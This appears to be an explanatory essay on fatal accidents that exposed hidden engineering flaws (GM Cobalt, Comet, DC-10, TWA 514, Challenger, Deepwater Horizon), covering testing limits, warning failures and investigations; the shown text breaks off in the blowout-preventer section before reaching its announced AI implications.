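# Fatal accidents that first exposed hidden engineering flaws, and what they imply for AI

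## Why a dangerous flaw can stay hidden until people die

Cars, airliners, drilling rigs and other engineered products have sometimes carried a dangerous flaw for years before the public heard of it, in the worst cases because people had died. One well-documented example is the ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt, a small car from General Motors (GM). The switch turned so easily that a driver could knock the key from "run" to "accessory" while on the road. The engine then stopped and the power steering and power brakes failed, which made a crash more likely, and the airbags could no longer fire to protect people in one. GM began its recall in February 2014, and the recall grew to 8.7 million vehicles in the United States. *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts*, an audit of the US road-safety regulator, linked the switch to more than 110 deaths and 220 injuries.

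GM asked a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to find out why the recall had taken so long. Valukas (2014), in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, told US senators that one engineer had approved the switch even though it fell far below GM's specification. Other engineers knew from the start of production that the car could stall while moving, but did not consider this a safety issue. Those who investigated the stalls in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that the airbags also stopped working. In 2006 the engineer who had approved the original switch approved a stiffer one without changing the part number. For years afterwards, investigators could not explain why cars that seemed to have the same switch had such different accident records before and after the 2008 model year.

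A *hidden flaw* is a dangerous weakness in a product already in use that its users and the public do not know about, though people inside the company may. The term covers four situations. An *unknown flaw* is a weakness that nobody had recognised before the accident. An *unshared finding* is evidence of a flaw that some insiders had but that did not reach those who could act on it. A *misjudged finding* is evidence that reached the people responsible, who wrongly rated it as not dangerous. A *concealed finding* is evidence that someone deliberately withheld or falsified.

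The Cobalt case shows how these kinds of finding can occur together in one company. The stalling was a misjudged finding. The link between the switch and the airbag failures was an unshared one. GM's databases held information that tied the two together, and people outside GM made the connection as early as 2007, but the staff investigating the airbags did not. The unchanged part number looks like a concealed finding, and Valukas testified that the engineer later falsely told GM's safety staff that the switch had never changed. But concealment requires intent, which is hard to establish. According to CBS News, the engineer maintained under oath that he did not remember authorising the change.

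### Why testing misses rare failures

Manufacturers test their products before they sell them. Much of the reason why tests miss rare failures is arithmetic. Suppose that a product fails with the same small probability p on every trial, and that no trial influences the next. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. A clean record fits p = 0, but it also fits a range of larger values. To find the largest one that is still believable, statisticians conventionally look for the p at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

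(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

The *rule of three* puts the 95% upper bound on a failure rate at about 3/n after n trials without a failure. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, for any n above 30, as a caution against reading too much into complication rates of zero. A surgeon who has performed 100 operations of a new kind without a disaster can rule out, with 95% confidence, a disaster rate above about 3%, but not a lower rate.

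Aviation works to much lower failure rates, such as a target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Setting 3/n equal to 10^-9 gives n = 3 billion failure-free hours. One aircraft flying day and night would need about 340,000 years to reach that total, and a thousand aircraft would need 340 years. A test programme of, say, 5,000 failure-free hours supports a bound of one failure in about 1,700 hours, which is 600,000 times the target rate. Even this bound assumes that the tests resemble ordinary use. If no tester ever knocks the key, the test hours provide no evidence about what happens when a user does.

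In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center examined the same problem for computers that control systems such as aircraft and reactors. Software does not wear out. Its faults are present from the first day and cause failures when a particular input triggers them. Butler and Finelli took a target ten times stricter, a failure probability of 10^-9 over a ten-hour flight, and calculated how long a tester would have to wait to see one failure. It would take about 1.1 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

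They then tried the available shortcuts, one of which is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In an experiment whose data they reused, a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend held, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

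Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the output that the majority agree on. If each version errs once in a million inputs, and errs independently of the others, two of them will be wrong together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But the versions may not err independently. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than independence would allow. For very reliable programs, testing can't establish whether failures are independent. Versions that fail together once in ten million hours would probably get through a century of testing without a joint failure, and would look independent.

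Slow systems are an exception. A program that takes one input a month, and that a tester can run quickly, would need only about 16 days of testing, but a flight-control computer takes ten or more inputs a second. Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either settle for a level of reliability low enough to test or give up on demonstrating it by experiment, and they found neither option appealing. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise judged the levels that anyone can justify scientifically to be "relatively modest". Such software may still be excellent, but a clean test record cannot establish that, so confidence has to come from examining and reasoning about the design, and that reasoning can have gaps too.

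Customers use a product for far more hours than any test programme can. If each of the 8.7 million recalled GM vehicles ran for an hour a day, together they would pass three billion hours in under a year. Rare failures therefore tend to appear first in public use. Reports of them are scattered among owners, garages, police and insurers, and somebody has to gather them and notice the pattern.

### How warnings accumulate unread

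In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), the British sociologist Barry Turner described an *incubation period* before a disaster, when events that contradict what people believe about a hazard accumulate without anyone noticing or understanding them, until some incident exposes them all at once. According to Choo (2008), in *Organizational disasters*, his evidence was 84 accident inquiry reports that the British government had published over eleven years. The retrospective *Barry Turner* lists the reasons he found for this failure to notice, including rigid assumptions, disregard of complaints from outsiders, reluctance to fear the worst, and "decoy" problems that draw attention away from a bigger one. The Cobalt's stalling was close to a decoy, since GM's committees debated whether fixing it was worth the cost without recognising that the airbags were being disabled. Ansell's *Disaster Incubation*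 relays a summary of Turner that lists five ways a warning can fail: nobody has the information, someone notes it without appreciating it, nobody assembles the pieces, subordinates do not pass bad news upwards, or the information fits no existing category. These cover unknown flaws and unshared or misjudged findings rather well, but none describes a person who hides the evidence on purpose.

In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, James Reason (1990), a psychologist at the University of Manchester, distinguished active failures from latent failures. Active failures are errors by pilots, drivers and control-room staff that do harm at once. Designers, managers, regulators and maintenance staff build latent failures into a system long before anything goes wrong. Reason later called latent failures *latent conditions*, which include poor design, undetected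 manufacturing defects, unworkable procedures and gaps in supervision, so a hidden flaw is one kind of latent condition. He compared them to pathogens that live in a body for years and cause disease only in combination with something else. No single one can get through a well-defended system's safeguards, so each can remain for a long time without causing harm. As evidence he cited a review of 180 significant events at nuclear power plants in 1983 and 1984, which found 387 root causes. A third were design deficiencies, and operators had initiated only about 8%. Reason acknowledged that the metaphor is worth little if investigators can identify latent failures only after an accident, and he called for general indicators that would show a system's state of health beforehand.

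Charles Perrow, an American sociologist who studied accidents, similarly objected to the whole method because accident investigations examine only the systems that failed and leave out those with the same characteristics that did not. Many companies may have many unread warnings without ever having a disaster.

### Who investigates, and what they can compel

After a fatal accident, several inquiries often run at the same time, with different questions and powers. A *safety board* is a public body that investigates accidents to prevent the next one and leaves legal blame to others. Examples include Indonesia's KNKT, the US Chemical Safety Board and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB covers every civil aviation accident in the country and significant accidents in other kinds of transport. It adopted 1,436 investigative reports and issued 131 new safety recommendations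 in 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. It can subpoena records and question witnesses under oath, but it cannot order a manufacturer to change anything, so it has to persuade the regulator or the company.

NTSB investigations end in a statement of *probable cause*, the board's official judgement of what most likely caused the accident. (In criminal law, the phrase refers to the standard police must meet for an arrest.) *Opening Remarks at the NTSB Investigative Hearing on UPS Flight 2976* (Homendy, 2026) sets out the rules for a hearing on a cargo plane crash that killed 15 people. Jennifer Homendy, the board's chair, allowed no cross-examination in the legal sense and no questions about fault, litigation or liability. Boeing, which is responsible for the aircraft's design, and UPS, which flew it, took part as parties because the investigators needed their technical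 knowledge. Companies and witnesses have less reason to guard their answers when those answers do not settle a damages claim, and US law keeps the board's conclusions out of such claims. Another reason to avoid questions of fault is Reason's point that blame tends to fall on the last person who touched the controls, and removing that person leaves the flaw in place. The drawback is that a finding of probable cause may explain exactly how a part broke without establishing who had known that it could.

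Other inquiries investigate that question. Committees of the US Congress can subpoena internal emails and summon executives to testify in public, though they cannot convict anyone. Prosecutors can use search warrants and grand-jury subpoenas, and can offer leniency to an insider who talks. They have to prove a crime, which usually means proving intent, so they are far more interested in concealed findings than in misjudged ones. They brought fraud charges against Takata over its airbags and against Boeing over the 737 MAX. Much of what prosecutors collect stays secret unless a case reaches court.

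Families who sue can use *discovery*, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and lawyers can question employees under oath. But settlements often keep what they learn confidential. Reporters can't force anyone to talk or hand over documents, so they depend on willing insiders, but they can publish without waiting for a verdict.

In 2013, an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer in a Cobalt lawsuit took apart switches from different years, compared them, and found the change that GM's own staff had failed to find. GM took another ten months to recall the car. Valukas investigated only after the recall. GM gave him access to more than 230 witnesses and 41 million documents, and he left the question of civil or criminal guilt to the authorities.

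### Judging a warning once the outcome is known

All of these investigators know the outcome, which makes them prone to *hindsight bias*, the tendency to overrate how foreseeable a known outcome was. Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, measured this bias using a war that few readers had heard of. Students read a passage of about 150 words on the fighting between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, then divided 100% among four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage, while each of four other groups read an extra sentence that presented one of the outcomes as what had really happened. With about 20 students in each group, those not told an outcome gave a British victory 33.8% on average, and those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. A false report of a Gurkha victory also raised the estimate for that outcome, from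 21.3% to 38.4%. Across four events and six versions of the experiment, reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

Two more of Fischhoff's results bear directly on accident inquiries. The first is that knowing the outcome changes which evidence looks important. Students rated how much each fact in the passage had mattered on a seven-point scale. The fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" was rated 4.28 by students who did not know the outcome and 5.78 by those who believed that the British had won. The second is that people mostly cannot set aside an outcome they know. In another experiment, Fischhoff told students the outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without it, but they still judged it 9.2 percentage points more likely than students who had not been told.

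FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public register of replications, lists two failed attempts to repeat the work, in 2024 and 2025. It also lists one success, a 2021 study of 890 people that repeated the second experiment. The exact size of the effect is therefore uncertain. Fischhoff took the idea partly from Roberta Wohlstetter's earlier history of Pearl Harbor. Wohlstetter wrote that "after the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear," but beforehand the warnings of a Japanese attack were mixed in with many other signals.

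Judging a warning fairly means considering what its reader knew at the time and how many other warnings they had received. Before NHTSA acted on the GM ignition switch, a driver had written to the agency: "Even with the slightest touch, the car will shut off in motion." After more than 110 deaths, the letter reads like a complete diagnosis. But it was one of 9,266 complaints the agency had received about the recalled cars, according to The Regulatory Review's *Reforming Automobile Defects Investigations* (2015). Between half and three quarters of complaints to the agency named the wrong part, about a quarter had too little information to show whether there was a safety problem, and drivers couldn't attach documents to the form. An official could have passed over that one letter without being careless. The agency's decision not to investigate the airbag failures is harder to excuse, because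 its own staff had already identified them as a possible safety issue. GM's delay is even harder to excuse, because by 2011 its staff had seen a pattern of airbags failing to deploy and suspected the switch, and its outside lawyers had warned that it might face punitive damages for the delay.

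## From the Comet to Challenger, 1954 to 1986: what early inquiries found that engineers had known

### The Comet's pressure cabin

The de Havilland Comet, which began passenger service in May 1952, was the first jet airliner. It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners, and its cabin had to hold in about 50% more pressure than theirs. On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The British airline BOAC stopped its Comet flights while a committee of engineers looked for the cause. They thought fire was the most likely cause and modified every part they suspected. In March the head of the Air Safety Board, which advised the government, told the minister that nobody had found a satisfactory explanation and that he could not rule out a link with an earlier Comet crash in a storm near Calcutta. He still recommended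 resuming flights, and Comets carried passengers again from 23 March. On 8 April another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21.

The committee had considered metal fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated loads, but mainly in the wings. The cabin seemed safe because de Havilland had put a test section through 18,000 cycles of pressure. A cabin goes through one cycle on each flight, and the Elba aircraft had made only 1,290 pressurised flights and the Naples aircraft 900.

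Arnold Hall, director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre at Farnborough, decided to test a whole cabin anyway. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Civil Aircraft Accident* (1955), the report of a public inquiry under the judge Lord Cohen, explains the method. Hall's engineers placed a Comet in a tank, filled both the tank and the cabin with water, and repeatedly pumped extra water into the cabin to imitate the pressure of a flight. Because water barely compresses, a cabin full of it would split gently and leave the evidence in place, whereas a cabin full of air would have exploded like a 500-pound bomb. The water outside also supported the weight of the water inside, which would otherwise have strained the structure in ways that flight does not.

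This Comet had already made 1,230 pressurised flights. After the equivalent of another 1,830, or 3,060 in all, the cabin split at the corner of a window. Algae from the water had discoloured part of the crack, so that part had been open for several cycles before the crack spread. Engineers then measured the strain near the window corners and estimated a peak stress of 43,000 pounds per square inch, about two thirds of what the metal could bear. De Havilland's own figure was 28,000, but that was an average over two or three inches of skin. Meanwhile an Italian fishing boat had recovered a piece of the Elba aircraft's cabin roof, with signs of fatigue beside the corner of another window. The different lifetimes of the three aircraft were consistent with fatigue, since structures built to the same drawings can differ by a factor of nine or more in the number of cycles they survive at high stress.

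That left the question of why de Havilland's test section had lasted so much longer. British rules required a cabin to withstand one and a third times its working pressure without permanent deformation, and de Havilland had tested this section to twice the working pressure. The company and the board that certified British aircraft both believed that a cabin that survived such a test would never fail from fatigue in service. In 1953, when regulators were drafting the first fatigue requirements for cabins, de Havilland pressurised the same section about 16,000 more times before it cracked at a window corner. The Comet's planned life was only 10,000 flights, so the margin seemed ample.

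The earlier overload, at twice the working pressure, had permanently stretched the metal at the window corners while the metal around it stayed elastic. When the pressure came off, the surrounding skin sprang back and squeezed the stretched spots, so every later cycle at normal pressure strained them less. *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a history by the US Federal Aviation Administration, points out that no Comet in service had gone through this treatment. De Havilland had unintentionally made its test cabin tougher than any it sold, then used it to predict how long the others would last. Cohen's technical advisers also found that the test section ended in a stiff bulkhead close to the windows, which could have altered the stresses around them.

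R. H. T. Harper, de Havilland's chief structural engineer, told the inquiry he had known that the overload might lengthen the section's life, but had thought the margin big enough to cover it. Cohen considered this reasonable given what was known at the time, and blamed nobody. His verdict is easier to accept because the certifying board had shared the company's belief. The Comet's short fatigue life was an unknown flaw, though Harper had noticed and misjudged a small part of the problem. From July 1956 British rules required a fatigue test on a complete cabin that had not been used for strength tests.

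### The DC-10's cargo door

The McDonnell Douglas DC-10, a wide-bodied airliner, had a flaw that many people knew about before anyone died from it. Its rear cargo door opened outwards, so cabin pressure tended to push it open. An electric actuator latched the door by turning four hooks around rollers on the door sill, far enough that pressure could not force them back. A ground worker then pulled down an outside handle, which slid a lockpin behind each hook and closed a small vent door. If the hooks had stopped short, the pins would be blocked, the handle would not go down and the vent would stay open, so the aircraft could not pressurise.

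This safeguard required a stiff linkage, but the linkage could bend. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report American Airlines, Inc. McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA near Windsor* (1973) describes tests in which a push of about 120 pounds on the handle bent the mechanism enough for the handle to go down and the vent to close with the pins disengaged. The same bending could trip the switch that turned off the cockpit warning light, so the door would appear locked to both the worker and the flight crew. As the aircraft climbed, the force on the half-closed hooks passed through the linkage to two bolts, which the manufacturer roughly estimated would break at a pressure difference of 4.5 pounds per square inch.

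When the door came off, the hold lost its air at once while the passenger cabin above was still pressurised, and the pressure broke the floor between them. The cables that worked the tail controls ran through the floor beams, so the collapse could also disable those controls.

On 12 June 1972, a worker in Detroit closing a cargo door on American Airlines Flight 96, a DC-10, found the handle stiff and forced it with his knee. The door blew off at 11,750 feet near Windsor, Ontario, part of the floor collapsed, and the rudder jammed. The pilots steered by running the engines at different power and landed with 67 people on board, 11 of whom had minor injuries. It was a *near miss*, an event that could have become a far worse accident. There had been earlier warnings. Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*, which followed a 1979 crash in Chicago, reported that a cargo door had blown off in certification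 tests in 1970 and that the FAA had ordered a correction. Three airlines had since complained that the latch actuators were failing, and two weeks before Windsor, McDonnell Douglas had recommended thicker wiring to give them more power. The change was optional, and American had not yet made it.

The NTSB asked the FAA to require a lock that made it physically impossible to stow the handle unless the pins were in place, and vents to relieve the pressure on the floor. The FAA's western office was already preparing an *airworthiness directive*, a legally binding order to inspect, change or stop flying a type of aircraft. But according to RealClearHistory's *Design Disaster That Doomed Turkish Air 981* (2019), the FAA's administrator, John Shaffer, spoke to the president of McDonnell Douglas's Douglas division, and the two agreed that the situation did not call for a far-reaching order. Instead,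 the company would send airlines service bulletins, which recommend work but do not require it. On 7 July Shaffer wrote to the NTSB that all operators were checking their doors and would make the necessary modifications within 300 flying hours. He added that complete venting might not be feasible.

Dan Applegate, an engineer at Convair, the General Dynamics division that built the DC-10's fuselage under contract, did not think the changes went far enough. He wrote in a memorandum to a superior that he expected the door to cause the loss of aircraft over the twenty or more years that DC-10s would fly, and that Convair should raise the matter urgently with McDonnell Douglas. Design News' *Designed for Disaster* reports that Convair's management decided this was not its responsibility, because it assumed McDonnell Douglas already knew about the problems. The memorandum became public through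 the lawsuits that followed the next accident.

On 3 March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 left Paris for London. Its cargo door came off at about 11,000 feet, the floor gave way under a much heavier load of passengers than at Windsor, and the cables to the tail snapped. The aircraft hit a forest 77 seconds later, killing all 346 people on board. One of the service bulletins had called for a support plate to stop anyone forcing the door handle. The manufacturer had recorded the plate as fitted to this aircraft, but investigators found that nobody had fitted it. The lockpins were also out of adjustment. The worker who closed the door in Paris noticed nothing unusual, and nobody had looked through the small window for checking the pins.

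The French commission of inquiry concluded that all the risks had been evident since Windsor, and recommended that regulators use airworthiness directives whenever safety is at serious risk, whatever the cost. The FAA has since questioned whether a directive would have prevented the crash, because the paperwork recorded the work as complete. That is a fair objection to a directive that merely made the bulletins compulsory, but it is weaker against what the NTSB had asked for, which was a lock that could not appear closed when it wasn't and a floor that would survive the loss of a door. The FAA made the bulletins compulsory four days after the crash and ordered a new locking system within three weeks. In 1975 it ordered stronger or better-vented floors in all wide-bodied airliners, including those of Boeing, Lockheed and Airbus. In *The Great DC-10 Mystery*, Time reported the NTSB's estimate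 that only about half of the board's recommended design changes became directives.

Convair did not share Applegate's warning with McDonnell Douglas, but the company would have learned little from it about the mechanism that it did not already know from Windsor. The warning mainly added Applegate's judgement that crashes would follow. McDonnell Douglas and the FAA had the same facts and considered them less urgent, so misjudging the danger was a more important failure than withholding the warning. Convair's managers were still wrong to stay silent, because they did not ask McDonnell Douglas what it knew.

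### TWA 514 and the Aviation Safety Reporting System

Nine months after the Paris crash, on 1 December 1974, a Boeing 727 flying as TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in cloud. The aircraft was sound, but its pilots and the controller understood a routine phrase differently. The controller cleared the pilots for the approach to runway 12 while they were at 7,000 feet. They thought they could descend immediately to the lowest altitude for the final part of the approach, but the controller expected them to stay above the high ground on the way in. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 727-231 N54328, Sunday 1 December 1974* quotes the captain on the cockpit recording saying, "Eighteen hundred is the bottom," and the first officer replying, "Start down." A horn sounded when the aircraft was 100 feet above the ground, and again six seconds later, just before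 it struck a mountain 25 nautical miles west of the airport. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975) reports that all 92 people on board died.

NTSB investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same ground on the same approach six weeks earlier. The pilots reported it through an anonymous safety reporting scheme that United had recently set up, and the airline warned its own crews about the approach. United and its pilots had followed the scheme, but there was no established way to pass one airline's near miss on to another airline's pilots, and the warning did not reach TWA's crews. Applegate's finding had also gone unshared, but in that case managers at Convair had considered passing a warning on and chosen not to.

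The crash prompted calls for a national confidential reporting system, as the Flight Safety Foundation recounts. The FAA started one in 1975 and promised some protection from punishment, but pilots and controllers were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA, which had aviation expertise and no power to penalise anyone, took over collecting the reports in 1976. The programme became the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

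The system is confidential. People who file reports give their names so that NASA's analysts can call back with questions, and the analysts remove the names before they store or share the reports. The FAA agreed not to use the reports to punish people, and to waive penalties for unintentional violations that the person involved reports promptly. The scheme doesn't cover accidents or crimes. When a report points to a hazard, the analysts alert whoever can correct it, so a warning no longer has to stay inside the airline where it began. One ASRS newsletter lists recent alerts, including ones about ambiguous taxiway signs in Louisiana, a failed autopilot component on a Boeing 747, and false ground-proximity warnings near an airport in California. Because people choose whether to report, the number of reports can't show how common a hazard is. NASA also has no authority to make anyone fix it.

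### Challenger's O-rings

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. A seal had failed in one of the two solid-fuel rocket boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol made in segments. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint between segments. When a booster ignited, the pressure inside made its casing bulge, which opened a small gap at the joint, and the first ring had to spring outwards to fill it within a fraction of a second. If the ring moved too slowly, hot gas could get past it (engineers called this blow-by) and burn the rubber away. The second ring was a backup, but the same bulging could lift it out of place. Cold rubber is stiff and springs back slowly. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the inquiry, demonstrated this at a televised hearing by clamping a piece of O-ring and putting it in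 a glass of iced water.

Since 1981, engineers had been finding burnt O-rings in boosters recovered after flights. In December 1982 NASA gave the joint that the O-rings sealed its most serious rating, Criticality 1, because the joint had no backup and its failure could destroy the shuttle. In January 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, inspected the boosters from the coldest launch up to then, at 53°F (12°C), and found massive blow-by (hot gas leaking past a seal). That July, after damage to a second ring showed that the first had failed, NASA imposed a launch constraint, which barred shuttle flights until someone resolved the problem or formally waived the constraint. NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, waived it for every flight that followed.

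Boisjoly (1985), in *Memo from R. M. Boisjoly to R. K. Lund*, warned Thiokol's vice president of engineering on 31 July that the seals could fail disastrously. In an account published by the Online Ethics Center, Boisjoly recalled that an attempt to form a team to work on the problem had virtually failed twelve days earlier. The memo led to a team, which first met on 15 August. But Boisjoly's boss stamped the memo "company private", and few people saw it for the next seven months.

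On 27 January 1986, the day before the launch, the overnight forecast was 18°F (−8°C). Boisjoly's *Telecon Meeting* describes how Thiokol's engineers spent the day persuading their managers to oppose any launch below 53°F. They made that recommendation to NASA in a teleconference that evening, and Mulloy challenged it. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, during which a senior executive, Jerry Mason, told Robert Lund, who had received Boisjoly's memorandum, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. After the break, Thiokol recommended launching.

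The public might not have heard of this teleconference without Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager who had taken part from the launch site and who told the presidential commission investigating the accident about it. According to the Online Ethics Center, McDonald had also learned that a NASA manager on the call, Stanley Reinartz, had not passed the engineers' concerns to more senior officials. On 14 February the commission's chairman, former secretary of state William Rogers, met with the participants and told them to hand over all their notes, including private ones. GlobalSpec relates that, by Boisjoly's account, Thiokol's managers and lawyers had advised the engineers to answer only yes or no. Boisjoly instead read the July memorandum aloud at a hearing on 25 February.

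The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's *Report to the President* (1986) also reproduced the flight record in a form that nobody had shown at the teleconference. A graph of only the flights with damaged O-rings has no obvious pattern, since damage occurred at 75°F as well as at 53°F. A second graph by the commission adds the flights without damage, and almost all of those were warm. By the commission's count, 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above had damage, as did all 4 flights at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the 4 coldest of 24 flights would all be among the 7 damaged ones is

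C(20,3) / C(24,7) = 1,140 / 346,104

or about 1 in 300. This calculation makes the case look stronger than it was that evening, because it picks the dividing line after seeing the data. But all the data existed before the launch. The commission found that the people on the call had considered temperature only for the flights with damage, and that comparison hid the pattern.

### Did the managers knowingly gamble?

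In a chapter titled "An Accident Rooted in History", the Presidential Commission wrote that managers at NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the joint as a problem, then failed to fix it, and finally accepted it as a flight risk. Even as the damage got worse, NASA had played it down in briefings to its own leadership. Many people concluded that managers had known the danger and risked seven lives to keep to a schedule.

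The American sociologist Diane Vaughan began with a similar suspicion but rejected it in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She tested for misconduct by checking whether managers had broken rules. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she describes choosing the three most controversial apparent violations in the commission's report to study closely. She found that NASA's rules allowed all three. Setting aside a launch constraint, for example, was a standard procedure with its own paperwork, even though it looks reckless to an outsider.

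Vaughan called what happened the *normalization of deviance*. The first O-ring damage, in 1981, was a departure from the design, which allowed for none. Engineers analysed it, calculated that the ring would still seal with considerably more damage, and recommended flying again. The next damage fell within what they had already accepted. When worse damage came, they repeated the analysis and widened the limit. Each decision was a small step from the one before, and each safe return seemed to confirm it. By 1985 people were treating damage that would have alarmed them in 1981 as routine, and they could do so without believing that they were gambling.

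The best evidence for Vaughan's reading is that Thiokol's engineers, not just its managers, had supported flying with damaged seals for years. The paperwork from those reviews predates the accident, so hindsight could not have biased it. Hundreds of other shuttle parts also had a Criticality 1 rating, so the seals' rating is less damning than it looks in isolation. Vaughan's account also explains why the 53°F limit met such resistance. Thiokol had never before proposed a temperature limit for launches, and its engineers could not say how likely the seals were to fail below 53°F.

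The final evening fits the harsher reading better. Lund later testified that Thiokol normally had to prove that a launch was safe, but that night had to prove that it was not. Thiokol's engineers had explicitly recommended against launching, and nobody gave them new evidence before their managers overruled them. A gradual shift in standards can explain why Mulloy found the recommendation unconvincing, but it does much less to explain why Reinartz did not mention the recommendation to the officials who would make the final decision.

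## Deepwater Horizon, 2010: a failed well and a safety device that could not close it

Several companies each held part of the evidence about Macondo, an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico, whereas NASA and one contractor had held almost all the evidence about Challenger's seals. BP leased the site and designed the well. Transocean owned the drilling rig, Deepwater Horizon, and employed most of its crew. Halliburton supplied the cement, and Cameron made the *blowout preventer*, a tall stack of valves on the seabed that a crew can close if the well gets out of control. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up the well and exploded on the rig. Eleven people died and 17 were seriously injured. The rig sank two days later, and the well leaked for 87 days, causing the largest offshore oil spill up to that time.

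### The well and its barriers

The Macondo well lay under about 5,000 feet of water and went down another 13,000 feet through rock. By April 2010 BP had found oil there, and the rig's last job there was to seal the well until a production facility could arrive.

During drilling, the weight of the drilling mud, a dense fluid that fills the well, keeps oil and gas in the rock. The pressure at the bottom of a column of fluid, in pounds per square inch (psi), is roughly

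pressure = 0.052 × density × depth

with density in pounds per US gallon and depth in feet. Macondo's mud weighed about 14 pounds per gallon, so 18,000 feet of it pressed on the reservoir with about 13,100 psi. The oil and gas pushed back with a little under 12,000 psi. Before leaving, the crew had to replace the top 8,400 feet of mud with seawater, which weighs about 8.6 pounds per gallon. That lowered the pressure at the bottom to

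0.052 × (8.6 × 8,400 + 14 × 9,600) ≈ 10,700 psi

which was at least 1,000 psi too little. From then on, the cement at the bottom of the well had to hold the reservoir back, and the blowout preventer was the backup.

US rules at the time did not specify how many barriers a well needed. Transocean and BP each required two, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014). Both companies counted an open blowout preventer as one of the two, assuming the crew or an automatic system would close it in time.

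### What happened on 20 April

Halliburton's crew pumped cement to the bottom of the well on the night of 19 April and finished soon after midnight. They used cement foamed with nitrogen because ordinary cement might have been heavy enough to crack the weak rock around the well. If the bubbles in foamed cement merge or escape before it sets, the cement can become too porous to hold back gas. The pumping seemed to go well, so BP sent home a specialist team that had been standing by to check the cement with instruments.

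Later that day the crew ran a *negative-pressure test*, which imitates the removal of the mud by lowering the pressure inside the well. If the cement is sound, nothing flows and the pressure stays at zero, but if it leaks, the pressure builds up again. The drill pipe showed 1,400 psi, while the kill line, a second pipe into the same part of the well, showed no pressure and no flow. The two pressures should have matched, so there was probably a blockage or a wrongly set valve. BP's surviving supervisors recalled that a Transocean crew member, who died that night, had explained the 1,400 psi as a "bladder effect", in which the mud above pressed on the fluid below. Experts who later examined the test knew of no such effect. The supervisors relied on the kill line, and by 8 p.m. they had declared the test a success.

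The crew then began pumping seawater in to push the mud out. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board simulated the flow and estimated that the pressure at the bottom of the well fell below the reservoir's at about 8:51. Just after 9:08 the crew stopped the pumps to check whether the returning fluid was free of oil-based mud. It looked clean, so they sent it overboard. The Board estimated that by then about nine barrels of oil and gas were entering the well every minute, and that the rig had received about 60 barrels more fluid than it should have over 16 minutes, which was enough to notice, but nobody reacted. At 9:31 the driller looked into an odd difference in pressure, and soon afterwards mud and seawater spilled onto the rig.

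At about 9:43 the crew closed part of the blowout preventer, but it leaked. They also redirected the flow from the rig floor into a tank that separates gas from mud. The flow was too great for the tank, and gas spread over the rig. At about 9:47 they closed another part of the preventer, which sealed the well around the drill pipe. But a lot of gas was already above the preventer, rising through the *riser*, the pipe that connects the well to the rig. The first explosion came at about 9:49. A few minutes later a crew member pressed the emergency button that should have cut the drill pipe, closed the well and released the rig, but nothing happened.

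When the crew first used the preventer, a lot of gas was already above it, and more leaked past during the four minutes before the pipe closed off. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board judged that a tight seal at 9:43 would probably have made the explosion less severe and the fire shorter. The seal would not have removed the gas already in the riser, which had got there because the cement failed, the crew misread the test and nobody noticed the inflow in time. The long spill happened because the preventer later failed to keep the well shut.

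### How the blowout preventer worked, and its hidden faults

The preventer contained several devices for closing the well. The crew first tried an annular preventer, a thick rubber ring that squeezes around whatever is in the well. The fast flow probably wore away the rubber as the ring closed. The crew then used pipe rams, which close around the drill pipe from both sides. If everything else fails, a *blind shear ram* drives two blades through the drill pipe and then seals the hole.

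An automatic system, the *deadman*, could trigger the blind shear ram without anyone on the rig. It acted when three things had all failed: electrical power and signals from the rig, communication between the preventer's two control units, and hydraulic pressure. The explosion probably cut all three. The control units, called the blue pod and the yellow pod, did the same job. Each had two computers, and any one of the four should have been able to complete the deadman sequence alone.

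To close the ram, a computer sends current through a wire coil in a *solenoid valve*. The coil becomes a magnet, lifts a plunger and lets pressurised fluid through to the ram. Each valve had two coils, one for each computer, and either coil could open the valve alone. Each computer had its own 9-volt battery, and the two computers shared a 27-volt battery that powered the coils.

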